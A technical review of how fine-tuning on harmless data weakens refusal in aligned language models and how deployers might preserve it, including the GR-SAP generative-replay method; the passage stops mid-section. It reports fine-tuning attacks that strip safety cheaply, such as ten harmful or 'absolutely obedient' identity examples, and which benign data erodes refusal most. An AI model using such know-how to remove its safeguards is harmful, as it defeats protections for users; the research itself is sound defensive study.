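# Preserving Safety Behavior During Fine-Tuning Without Access to the Original Data

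## What fine-tuning can erase and what deployers lack

Fine-tuning a language model means training it further on a smaller set of examples, usually to make it better at one job. Before release, developers fine-tune most chat models to refuse harmful requests and answer honestly, a stage called alignment. Fine-tuning an aligned model again can weaken those behaviors, even if the new examples are harmless. The usual remedy is to mix in some alignment data, the examples and preferences that first taught the model those behaviors, but developers rarely publish it. The deployer, the person or organization doing the new fine-tuning, then has only the aligned model they received, called the parent model.

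### A mathematics tutor that refuses less

Suppose a deployer wants to build a tutor for school mathematics, so they download an open-weight chat model (one whose trained weights anyone can copy) and train it on a few thousand worked word problems. The model gets better at mathematics, but it also starts to answer some previously refused requests for help with crimes.

Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, tested almost exactly this case. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba, for one pass over 2,000 problems from GSM8K, a standard collection of grade-school word problems with solutions. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.2% to 68.4%. Refusal of 420 harmful prompts fell from 95.5% to 81.0%, averaged over five runs. The original model failed to refuse about 19 of the 420 prompts, and the fine-tuned model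 failed to refuse about 80. A deployer who checked only accuracy would have seen the improvement but missed the drop in refusals.

The size of the loss varies widely. Under the same recipe, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct still refused 97.8% of the harmful prompts after training on GSM8K, but only 49.6% after training on Alpaca, a public set of general instructions and answers. *RefusalGuard* (2026), however, reports that GSM8K training substantially damaged safety in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B, though less than harmful training data did. *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct's rate of unsafe answers on one set of test prompts rose from 10.5% to 21.5% in the first 3,000 steps of GSM8K training, then only to 22.9% by step 7,000. It seems hard to predict from the model's name or the subject of the data whether a given run will cause a large loss of safety.

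### The training and its vocabulary

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model prompts paired with the desired answers and adjusts the weights so that those answers become more probable. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For a prompt x and a desired answer of N tokens y₁ … y_N, training minimizes

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p_θ(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}),

where θ stands for the weights and p_θ for the probability the model gives each token. This loss has no term for anything outside the task data, the deployer's own examples. If a change in the weights helps with word problems and also makes refusals less likely, the loss registers only the help.

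Many deployers do not train all the weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so the model computes with W + BA. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-16 addition has about 131,000. This saves memory, and the deployer can recover the parent model by removing the addition. Heimann and Jacob's tutor, which was trained with rank-16 LoRA, shows that LoRA does not by itself protect refusal.

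Catastrophic forgetting happens when a network loses an old skill while training on a new one. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats alignment as the first task and the new data as the second. Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes the loss on the new data and does nothing to stop the alignment loss from rising. Catastrophic forgetting describes this pattern well enough, but it doesn't explain why harmless data should disturb refusal in particular.

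Two more terms come up in nearly every remedy. Before each token, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. KL divergence measures how far one such distribution lies from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)].

Suppose the parent model opens its response to a harmful request with a refusal 90% of the time and with compliance 10% of the time, and fine-tuning changes these to 60% and 40%. With natural logarithms, the divergence of the parent from the new model is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. It would be zero if nothing had changed. If the evaluator always takes the most likely opening, both models still refuse, so a count of refusals would show no difference. The divergence is also asymmetric (swapping the two models gives about 0.31), so a method has to specify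 the direction.

### Measuring refusal

Refusal means declining a request because fulfilling it would do harm. The oldest way to count refusals is keyword matching, in which a program searches each answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This takes little compute but is unreliable after fine-tuning. A model trained on terse solutions, for example, may still decline, but in words the program doesn't search for. Heimann and Jacob found that pattern matching undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models by an amount that depends on each model's style, and they used another language model as the judge instead.

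Most papers measure how often a model gives harmful answers rather than how often it refuses. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) defines this rate in the standard way, as the share of harmful test prompts that get an answer the judge classifies as unsafe. Papers call it the attack success rate or the harmful score, even when there is no attack, but "harmful response rate" is a plainer name. The judge may be a general-purpose model with written instructions or a guard model, which is a separate model trained to classify requests or answers as safe or unsafe. Fang and colleagues use a guard model.

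The harmful response rate and the refusal rate need not add up to 100%. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) scored harm and refusal with separate judges and found that 259 of 5,000 responses (5.2%) counted as both, because the model refused and then partly answered. Other responses counted as neither because they were evasive or off topic. Safety results are therefore not directly comparable between a paper that measures harm and one that measures refusal.

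Guard models also make mistakes. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 of them, and PolyGuard-8B, one of the better balanced, missed 9.58% of unsafe prompts and flagged 9.11% of safe ones. The test was demanding and covered prompts, so error rates on answers may well be lower. But if a guard model wrongly flagged 2% of safe answers, a perfectly safe model would show a harmful response rate of 2%. Differences of about one percentage point between two methods therefore deserve little weight.

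A model that refuses everything would score perfectly on all of these tests, so an evaluator also needs to check for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. The usual test, XSTest, includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) quotes one of them: "How can I not bomb the test at school?"

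In the over-refusal check, the parent refused 19.8% of 350 harmless prompts and the tutor refused 7.3%. The gap between the harmful and harmless refusal rates shrank only from 75.7 points to 73.7. The tutor mostly lost a general tendency to refuse, and it still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones nearly as well as the parent did. Some deployers would welcome the fall in false refusals, but the tutor also failed to refuse about 60 more of the 420 harmful requests than the parent did.

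### Measuring honesty

Honesty here means stating what the model believes and admitting what it does not know. "Belief" means the answer a model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt favors a different one. A model can lose its honesty and still refuse harmful requests, or the reverse. It may refuse every request for malware but invent a court case, or it may give a dangerous recipe but correctly mark the step it is unsure of.

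An evaluator can test the first half of the definition by asking a question neutrally, asking it again in a setting that rewards a false answer, and comparing the replies. To test the second half, the evaluator can ask questions the model cannot answer and count how often it says it doesn't know instead of making something up. This test also needs questions the model can answer as a control, because otherwise a model that always said it didn't know would get a perfect score.

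Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, use a rougher measure, TruthfulQA, which scores whether a model gives true answers to questions that invite popular misconceptions. A model that repeats a misconception it has learned loses the same mark as one that misstates what it believes, so TruthfulQA measures truthfulness directly and honesty only indirectly.

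Even so, their results are a good reason not to use one measure as a proxy for the other. They compared two ways of choosing which task examples to train on. The choice affected Qwen2.5-7B's harmful response rate less than Llama-3.1-8B's, but it affected Qwen's TruthfulQA score more. For Qwen, the harmful response rate differed by 1.8 points (8.4% against 10.2%) and the TruthfulQA score by 7.7 (50.2 against 42.5). For Llama, the differences were 5.0 and 4.0.

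### The first demonstration, in 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, first showed that harmless data can weaken refusal. They wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that got a 5. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat with Meta's official recipe and GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid service, for one pass over each dataset. They used the same system prompt before and after fine-tuning.

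| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

The damage was consistently worse for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for the other categories. An average over all 330 prompts hides this difference.

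Deliberate attacks did far more damage. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and raised its harmfulness rate to 88.8%. Ten examples with no harmful content, written to give the model a new identity as an absolutely obedient agent, raised the rate to 87.3%. A deployer with contaminated data, meaning task data that includes some examples of harmful compliance, therefore has a much worse problem than the mathematics tutor's owner.

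Qi and colleagues also added refusal examples from a public safety dataset to Alpaca and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on the mixture. The harmfulness rate was 21.8% with 250 examples, 19.7% with 500, and 22.1% with 1,000. These rates were lower than the 31.8% without them, but still far above the original 5.5%. Their explanation is that OpenAI had aligned the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between answers, and that imitating a few hundred refusals need not reproduce the result. The experiments used 2023 models and a single judge, so the exact rates are weak evidence about a 2026 model, but the newer experiments above support the basic finding.

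### What developers publish

If refusal examples from elsewhere are a poor substitute, a deployer would want the developer's own. But Fang and colleagues say that developers rarely disclose this data, even when they release the weights. Of the four model families they studied (OLMo 2, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral), only OLMo 2 came with its training corpus, which allows a comparison between the original examples and ones the model generated. The generated examples preserved refusal about as well as the originals.

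OLMo's developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), has kept up the practice. Olmo 3 also came with full training data, code and intermediate checkpoints, according to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*. The data from the later stages of training matters most to a deployer, since the web text used at the start contains little that teaches refusal. The European Open Source AI Index scores the two kinds of data separately for this sort of reason. Ai2 lists datasets among its post-training releases for Olmo 3, and The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* identifies the fine-tuning collection as Dolci.

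Few deployers start from OLMo, however. According to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), Chinese open models overtook American ones in adoption in the summer of 2025, and the gap has widened since. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen family passed 3 billion downloads in six months and that developers now consider it by default when choosing a model to fine-tune. *Hugging Face报告* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news account of the autumn review by the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and DeepSeek in most of the top places for popularity and counts over 170,000 models derived from Qwen. Alibaba's own figure in August was more than 300,000, but either number means a great many fine-tuning runs.

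Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases in August and found that none shipped the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. The Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* points out that half of the ten most used models in Mozilla's report carry an approved open-source license. Such a license governs what people may do with the released files but does not require the developer to release the data. A deployer who picks Qwen, Kimi or DeepSeek should assume that the alignment data is missing unless the release's documentation shows otherwise. That assumption rests on Mozilla's count and the pattern Fang and colleagues describe, not on a model-by-model audit of safety data.

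### Four levels of access

Without the alignment data, the available methods depend on how much of the model the deployer can reach.

| Access | What the deployer can do with it |
|---|---|
| Samples from the parent | Generate refusals and other answers, and mix them into the task data; have the parent rewrite task answers |
| The parent's logits | Train the new model to match the parent's probabilities, token by token |
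| The parent's weights | Penalize or restrict movement away from them; compute gradients; merge or repair models afterward |
| The unaligned base model | Subtract its weights from the parent's to estimate what alignment changed |

Anyone with the weights can compute the logits, and anyone with the full logits can draw samples. But they may not have the base model, because a developer may release only the chat model. Bach and colleagues needed both models in one analysis to measure whether fine-tuning had moved a model back toward its unaligned state.

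Some methods that seem to need only the parent model also need safety data. Alssum and colleagues test one that stores the parent's logits and compares them with the new model's during training, but the stored prompts come from the alignment data. They also test elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to the weights that matter most for safety and needs safety examples to estimate which weights those are. A deployer using either method must first find or generate such prompts. Alssum and colleagues' version of "learning without forgetting" doesn't need them because it compares the two models' internal states on the task data alone.

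A customer of a fine-tuning API has less control than someone who holds the weights. In the OpenAI service that Qi and colleagues used in 2023, the customer uploaded a file of conversations, chose the number of passes over it, and could then query the finished model, but OpenAI kept the weights. Such a customer can sample responses from the parent model and add them to the file, but cannot add a penalty to the loss or freeze part of the model. Other providers may offer logits or extra training settings, and terms change over time.

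In the arrangement Alssum and colleagues study, by contrast, the provider holds the safety data and controls the training procedure, so it could add refusal examples to every customer's fine-tuning job. The customer can check whether this worked only by sending the same harmful and harmless prompts to the model before and after fine-tuning.

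## Why harmless training data weakens refusal

A deployer can detect a drop in refusal by testing the model before and after fine-tuning, but cannot learn from that test what changed inside the model, and a method that protects the wrong thing will fail. Researchers have looked for the change at three levels. In the output, alignment may control little more than the first few words of an answer. In the model's internal states, the model may still recognize harm, but the link between that recognition and refusal breaks. In the weights, updates from training on an unrelated task may curve toward the few directions that refusal depends on.

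### Refusal in the first few tokens

Aligned models tend to open their refusals with stock phrases. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the 330 harmful prompts from the 2023 demonstration. They wanted to know how much of the model's safety depended on those openings.

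Researchers paired each prompt with a harmful answer written by a copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose safeguards they had removed. At each position in the answer, they gave an aligned model and its unaligned base model the prompt and the preceding tokens, then computed the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities for the next token. If alignment discouraged harmful content throughout an answer, the divergence would stay high. In both Llama and Gemma, it was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterward. After those first tokens, the aligned model continued the harmful answer much as the base model would.

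Such shallow training can look adequate because the probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its opening times the probability of the rest given that opening. Suppose these are 0.5 and 0.8 in the base model, for a product of 0.4. If alignment cuts the first to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the product falls to 0.0008. The model now seems safe, but only as long as the opening stays improbable.

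The first words of a response strongly affect whether it is harmful, even in a model with no alignment training. The Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the prompts, but to only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues forced it to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". A base model has already learned from ordinary writing that text that starts by declining rarely goes on to comply. Alignment training can therefore succeed by making a few stock openings more likely, and little in the training pushes it further, since people don't naturally write examples that refuse halfway through a harmful answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) makes the argument mathematically. If the early tokens largely determine the later ones, the later probabilities have small gradients, so most of the learning signal falls on the start of the refusal.

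Harmless data can disturb these openings because alignment also taught the model stock phrases for ordinary requests, such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" Task data often begins directly with the answer. The parent model gives those first tokens a low probability, so they produce large gradients, and Qi and colleagues suggest that the resulting updates also alter the refusal openings. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on SamSum, a set of dialogue summaries, its harmful response rate rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in ten training steps, then only to 25.5% after more than 600. On a database-query task, the rate reached 13.6% in ten steps and finished at 14.9%. Most of the increase in both cases came in the first ten steps, which is consistent with their hypothesis but doesn't prove it.

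Those measurements date from 2024. *SafeCOMM* (2025) found the same early peak in models fine-tuned on telecommunications data, but two later papers suggest that depth depends on how the developer aligned the model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared staged training with standard direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Its measure of average unsafe-token suppression at positions 20 to 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess each request before answering, and the change spread across the assessment and peaked near the decision. A recent parent model's safety behavior may therefore not be concentrated in its first five tokens, and a deployer can't repeat the 2024 comparison without the base model.

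### Recognition of harm without refusal

*When Safety Routing Breaks* argues that a model learns to represent harmful content before alignment, and that alignment teaches it to turn that representation into a refusal. The paper calls this step routing. It argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts routing but leaves much of the model's ability to recognize harmful content intact.

The main experiment started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which the researchers first trained on about 10,000 refusals until its harmful response rate was 0%. They then trained all its weights on 100 Alpaca examples for five passes, and the rate rose to 59.6%. Without the extra refusal training, the rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. This training was harsh enough to damage more than refusal. In the second run, the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6 to 55.0. With LoRA on the same number of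 examples, the harmful response rate was 2.4%.

The researchers used a logit lens to see what had changed. This method converts the internal state after each layer into token scores, as if that layer were the last. They compared the scores of the top refusal token and the top compliance token at the start of the answer. In the aligned model, the refusal score overtook the compliance score in the late layers. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher.

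They also used activation patching, copying internal states from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time. Copying the final layer's state restored 96.9% of the aligned model's margin in favor of refusal. This is largely expected, because only a normalization and the output matrix come after the final layer, so its state nearly determines the output. The weaker effect of earlier patches is more informative, because the fine-tuned model's later layers received a state from the aligned model and still moved the answer toward compliance. This suggests damage late in the network, although the patch covered only one position, and the later layers could still draw on the fine-tuned model's own states for the rest of the prompt.

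Fisher information, which estimates how strongly a model's outputs depend on each weight, supports the same conclusion. In one matrix of the final layer, sensitivity along the most sensitive direction rose 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science questions used as a comparison.

Other work also suggests that a model can carry a clear internal signal of harm while it writes a harmful answer instead of refusing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn partway through a harmful answer and read the model's internal state at that point. This state distinguished harmful from harmless answers more clearly as the answers grew longer.

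If harm recognition predates alignment, a model that slides back toward its base version should lose refusal before it loses harm recognition. Bach and colleagues found a partial slide. After training on the task examples with the largest gradients, Llama-3.1-8B was at a KL divergence of 0.51 from the base model and 0.14 from the aligned parent. After training on examples with moderate gradients, the figures were 0.68 and 0.06. Even the model trained on large-gradient examples, which was the more damaged of the two, was much closer to its parent than to the base. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a similar return toward the base model's probabilities after training on insecure code, which is not harmless data.

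### Curving toward the sensitive directions

The geometric explanation concerns why harmless training data weakens refusal more than chance would predict. A model has billions of weights, but refusal seems to depend on a small number of directions in weight space. If a task update pointed in a random direction, about d/n of its squared length would lie in d sensitive directions out of n. For 100 directions out of 3 billion, that is one part in 30 million, so training on word problems would leave refusal almost unchanged.

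Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that it misses only at first. They measure the loss of a skill such as refusal by the KL divergence of the parent from the new model on that skill's prompts. For a small weight change Δ this is about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the matrix of Fisher information for the skill. They then make three assumptions, which together they call the Alignment Instability Condition:

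1. A few directions account for nearly all the sensitivity in F.
2. The task gradient g starts almost at right angles to those directions.
3. As the weights move, the gradient turns toward those directions at some minimum rate γ.

After a short training time t, the weights have moved by

θ(t) − θ(0) = −t g + (t²/2)(∇g)g + …

By assumption 2, the first term produces no movement in the sensitive directions. The second term, which describes how the path bends, does produce such movement by assumption 3, and this movement grows with t². Damage grows with the square of the movement, so it grows with t⁴, which is the paper's main result. Doubling a short training time would multiply the damage by 16.

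A model with two weights, a and b, is enough to show how harmless training data can weaken refusal. Both weights start at zero. The task loss is −a(1 + b), which has no term for refusal, and damage to refusal is proportional to b². At the start, only a change in a lowers the task loss, so the first step doesn't change b. Once a is positive, raising b lowers the task loss too, so training also increases b. After a short time t, a is about t and b is about t²/2, so the damage is roughly proportional to t⁴.

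The evidence that this mechanism operates in real models is weaker than the mathematical argument for it. Springer and colleagues confirmed that a few directions dominate F, but they did not measure the bending in assumption 3 because doing so takes too much computation. They did measure how much the weight changes in finished models overlapped with the sensitive directions. This overlap score mostly separated the more damaging datasets from the less damaging ones under full fine-tuning, but did not do so clearly under LoRA. Even under full fine-tuning, the score does not show whether a model reached the sensitive directions by a curved path or a straight one. The fourth-power law also describes only early training, and it can be observed only where the approximation's third-order errors are small.

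Springer and colleagues call the damage "structurally inevitable" under their assumptions, but some of their own training runs did not cause it. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 1.11 before training and 1.10 after LoRA training on either SamSum or 100 GSM8K problems.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tested assumption 2 more directly by tracking the weights during training. They trained a model on harmful answers and used the resulting weight change as a "danger" direction. When they trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless Dolly examples, its weights moved along that direction, quickly at first and then more slowly. The model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 during the fast movement, then dropped below 1 as the movement slowed. The late collapse resembles the sudden failures that the fourth-power law should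 explain, but the slowing movement does not fit that explanation, because a path that starts at right angles to a direction and bends toward it should speed up along it. However, the danger direction is not the same as the sensitive directions in F, so this result counts against assumption 2 without refuting it.

### Which harmless examples do the most damage

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on different sets of 100 examples and tested it on 520 harmful instructions. Before fine-tuning, the model gave no harmful answers.

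| Training examples (100 in each set) | Harmful response rate |
|---|---|
| Random Alpaca examples | 13.0% |
| The same kind of random selection, with answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% |
| Alpaca requests for lists | 39.4% |
| Alpaca mathematics questions | 56.3% |
| Random GSM8K problems | 41.0% |
| Alpaca examples whose internal states most resembled those of harmful examples | 71.0% |
| Openly harmful examples | 65.8% |

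The rewriting result is the most informative because rewriting changed the format while keeping the content harmless. He et al. conjecture that training on list answers shifts the start of a response from "I'm sorry" to something like "1. The first step is", which would fit the first-token explanation.

Very short answers are another risk. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, looked for examples in harmless datasets that had an unusually large influence on the model. These examples did far more damage than random ones, and over 90% of them had exceptionally short answers. In a short answer, the opening tokens are most of what the model trains on. Bach and colleagues also found that large gradients came mainly from classification and other short-answer tasks, where the parent model would have written a long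 answer. Training Qwen2.5-7B on the fifth of Dolly with the largest gradients gave a harmful response rate of 18.4%, against 12.7% for a random fifth and 5.8% for a fifth with moderate gradients.

The subject matter of harmless training data is a poor guide to how much it will weaken refusal. Mathematics data weakened refusal more than general instructions did in Llama-2, but the order was reversed in Llama-3.2-3B, both in Heimann and Jacob's tests and in those of Springer and colleagues. A mismatch between the task answers and the parent model's usual way of answering seems a better warning sign, and this mismatch will differ from parent to parent. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that training on helpful answers to harmless prompts the parent would have refused can also weaken refusal of harmful requests.

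*When Safety Routing Breaks* reports that leaving out risky examples is not enough to preserve refusal. It ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients resembled those of harmful examples. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 least similar still gave a harmful response rate of 52.7%, against 76.2% for a random 100. The paper concludes that conflict between task gradients and safety is not the primary cause. But He and colleagues had already found this kind of ranking unreliable. When they ranked examples only by similarity to harmful ones, the bottom 100 gave a rate of 53.1%. When they also considered similarity to safe refusals, the bottom 100 gave 3.8%. The later experiment may therefore have tested a weak ranking, and better selection could preserve more refusal than its results suggest. *DataShield* (2026) also found that models trained on its low-risk examples stayed very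 close to the parent model's probabilities on harmful prompts.

### Testing the explanations against each other

The explanations lead to somewhat different predictions about remedies. No paper sets out all of these predictions, so some of the entries below are inferences.

| Explanation | A brief repair | Protecting the first tokens | A fixed constraint on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal lies in the first few tokens | Should work, since little needs restoring | Should prevent most of the loss | Helps if it keeps the openings in place |
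| Recognition survives but routing breaks | Should work, since the model still recognizes harm | Should help if it preserves the late layers' output | Helps if it covers the late layers |
| Training curves toward sensitive directions | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Should weaken as the sensitive directions change |

Brief repair can reverse the rise in harmful responses. *When Safety Routing Breaks* reports that ten safety examples returned the harmful response rate to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000. Starting each answer with a refusal phrase, with no new training, cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model with the most refusal training. The researchers take this as a sign that recognition of harmful requests had survived. The phrase is weak evidence, because a similar one had nearly the same effect on the Llama-2 base model, which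 had no alignment to preserve. The ten-example repair is stronger evidence, but the tests that accompanied it covered knowledge and reading comprehension, not over-refusal.

Protecting the first tokens gives a more complicated result. In their 2024 paper, Qi and colleagues used a training objective that held the first five tokens close to the parent's probabilities. After training on SamSum, the harmful response rate was 3.2%, against 23.4% with ordinary training. But they had also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, a common practice called warm-up, and they tested the two changes separately:

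| Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on | Ordinary | Warm-up only | Constraint only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SamSum (harmless) | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries (harmless) | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |

On harmless data, warm-up alone provided nearly all the protection. That agrees with the finding that most of the damage comes in the first ten steps, but it doesn't show that the first tokens are what needs protecting, because warm-up could just as well be protecting the late layers. The constraint made a difference on harmful data, where warm-up alone did nothing. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) instead protects selected safety tokens. For a deployer with harmless data, warm-up is worth trying first, since it needs neither alignment data nor a new objective.

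LoRA is only a rough test of the role of the weights, since it restricts the form of the update without specifically targeting refusal. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, the harmful response rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under LoRA was 2.4% after 100 Alpaca examples and 44.8% after 5,000. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went only from 4.5% to 9.1%. The geometric account predicts that protection weakens with longer training, but the other two accounts could easily explain it too.

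Springer and colleagues also argue that projecting updates away from the sensitive directions gives only temporary protection. Their main theorem does not establish this, because it describes unconstrained training and a fixed set of sensitive directions. In the two-weight example, holding b at zero throughout training would prevent all the damage, however strongly the task would otherwise change it. A fixed constraint fails only if the sensitive directions change as the other weights move. Springer and colleagues argue that they do, but only experiments can show how fast this happens in a real model and whether refusal has its own directions at all.

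The three explanations may well describe one process. The logit-lens and patching experiments both looked at the first generated token, so broken routing could be how a changed opening appears inside the model, and movement in the weights could break that routing. The explanations are less useful for understanding honesty, which has no stock opening to lose. For refusal, all three imply that fine-tuning has to preserve the parent's behavior on harmful prompts, but ordinary task data contains few or no such prompts.

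## Replaying safety examples generated by the parent model

Replay means mixing examples of an old behavior into new training so that the model keeps that behavior. A deployer who lacks the developer's examples of refusal can have the parent model write both the harmful requests and the refusals. Fang and colleagues built the fullest version of this, GR-SAP (generative replay for safety alignment preservation). All four models they tested it on had lower average harmful response rates than their parents. In Llama 3, however, nearly all of the gain came from correcting the parent's answers rather than from replaying them unchanged.

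### From stored examples to generated ones

*Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) rebuilds a model's general instruction data and mixes it with new task data. It traces replay to Robins, who in 1995 re-exposed a network to examples from its earlier tasks. In 2017, Shin and colleagues replaced the stored examples with synthetic ones from a generative model, which became known as generative replay. A language model can generate its own examples, so it needs no separate generator.

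Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, generated replay data in three steps. The base model wrote new examples after seeing two real ones, the latest fine-tuned model rewrote the answers, and a clustering algorithm picked a varied subset for the next round of training. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on five tasks in sequence and scored its answers by their overlap with reference answers. The final average was 32.3 without replay, 50.2 with a random 1% of the real data from earlier tasks, and 52.6 with synthetic examples. Training on all five tasks at once gave 52.8. Synthetic examples were at least as good as a small store of real ones. But the two examples shown to the base model came from real training data, which a deployer doesn't have, and the tasks were ones like translation and summarization,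 not refusal.

Magpie, a method from Xu and colleagues (2024), needs no demonstrations. It gives an aligned model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. The model continues the text by writing a plausible user request, which it can then answer. Xu and colleagues left open whether such requests were copies of the training data. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, using OLMo 2, whose training data is public. They generated a million samples and searched 939,000 fine-tuning examples for the closest match to each. Matching by spelling found almost no copies, but matching by meaning found many. For example, one generated arithmetic question had the same problem and solution as a training example but different incorrect answer choices.

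This gives some reason to expect that requests written by the parent will resemble the developer's. But the deployer can't choose their subject this way. The same kind of prompt made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write questions about Python and algebra, which would do little to preserve refusal.

### The steps of GR-SAP

GR-SAP uses a more specific prompt to get harmful requests. The full procedure has five steps:

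1. Generate requests. The deployer goes through 38 topics, such as theft, terrorism and privacy violation. For each one, a made-up user message tells the parent that it refused a specific request on that topic, and asks it to repeat the request and explain the refusal. The deployer also writes the start of the reply, "Sure, the specific request is", followed by an opening quotation mark. The parent then fills in a request. Fang and colleagues sampled 512 per topic, or 19,456 in all.
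2. Sample answers. The parent receives each request as a new message and answers it normally.
3. Filter the requests. A small language model measures how predictable each one is, and the deployer drops the most and least predictable 5%. The deployer also drops near-duplicates and requests that have little to do with their topic.
4. Revise unsafe answers. A guard model flags the answers it considers unsafe. The deployer then sends those requests again with an added instruction: "The above request is harmful. Please refuse it." The training example pairs the original request, without the instruction, with the refusal.
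5. Mix. The deployer combines these examples with the task data and runs ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

Steps 1 to 4 took about 13 minutes per model on one H100 graphics processor, and the deployer can reuse the examples for other tasks. Step 1 requires control over the start of the parent's reply, which a hosted service may not offer. Customers of such a service could instead take harmful requests from a public list and have the parent write the refusals. All 38 topics concern harm, so the examples cover refusal but not honesty.

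The mixing ratio r, 0.1 by default, is the share of all training examples that are synthetic. At that ratio, a set of 10,000 examples has 9,000 task examples and 1,000 synthetic ones. Fang and colleagues call a request difficult if the parent's first answer was unsafe, and easy otherwise. They draw half of the synthetic examples from each group if enough difficult ones exist, which here means 500 of each. Without this rule, difficult cases would be rare, because unsafe answers usually make up less than 10% of the generated set.

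The training objective is

L(θ′) = L_task(θ′) + λ L_synthetic(θ′), with λ = r / (1 − r),

where θ′ stands for the weights during fine-tuning and each L is an average loss per example. At the default ratio, λ is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. This weight assumes that every example counts equally. If the training program averages over tokens instead, the refusals can count for far more. Suppose each task answer is a single letter, as in a multiple-choice task, and each refusal has 100 tokens. Then the 1,000 refusals supply 100,000 answer tokens and the 9,000 task examples only 9,000.

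### Does the generated data match the developer's?

Fang and colleagues argue that the generated data is a reliable proxy for the alignment data. Let D_s be the distribution of the developer's requests and μ_s(y|x) the distribution of the developer's answers to a request x. Let D̂ be the distribution of the generated requests and P_θ(y|x) the parent's distribution of answers. If C_s and Ĉ are the two full distributions of requests and answers, then

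KL(C_s‖Ĉ) = KL(D_s‖D̂) + E[KL(μ_s(·|x)‖P_θ(·|x))],

where E is an average over the developer's requests. The first term is the query shift, meaning how far the generated requests differ from the developer's. The second is the alignment residual, meaning how far the parent's answers differ from the ones the developer used to teach it.

This equation is an identity and holds for any two datasets, good or bad. The argument depends on showing that both terms are small. For the query shift, Fang and colleagues rely on MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 that compares how two collections of text are spread across clusters of similar meaning. Identical collections score 1. They compared several safety datasets with OLMo 2's original alignment data:

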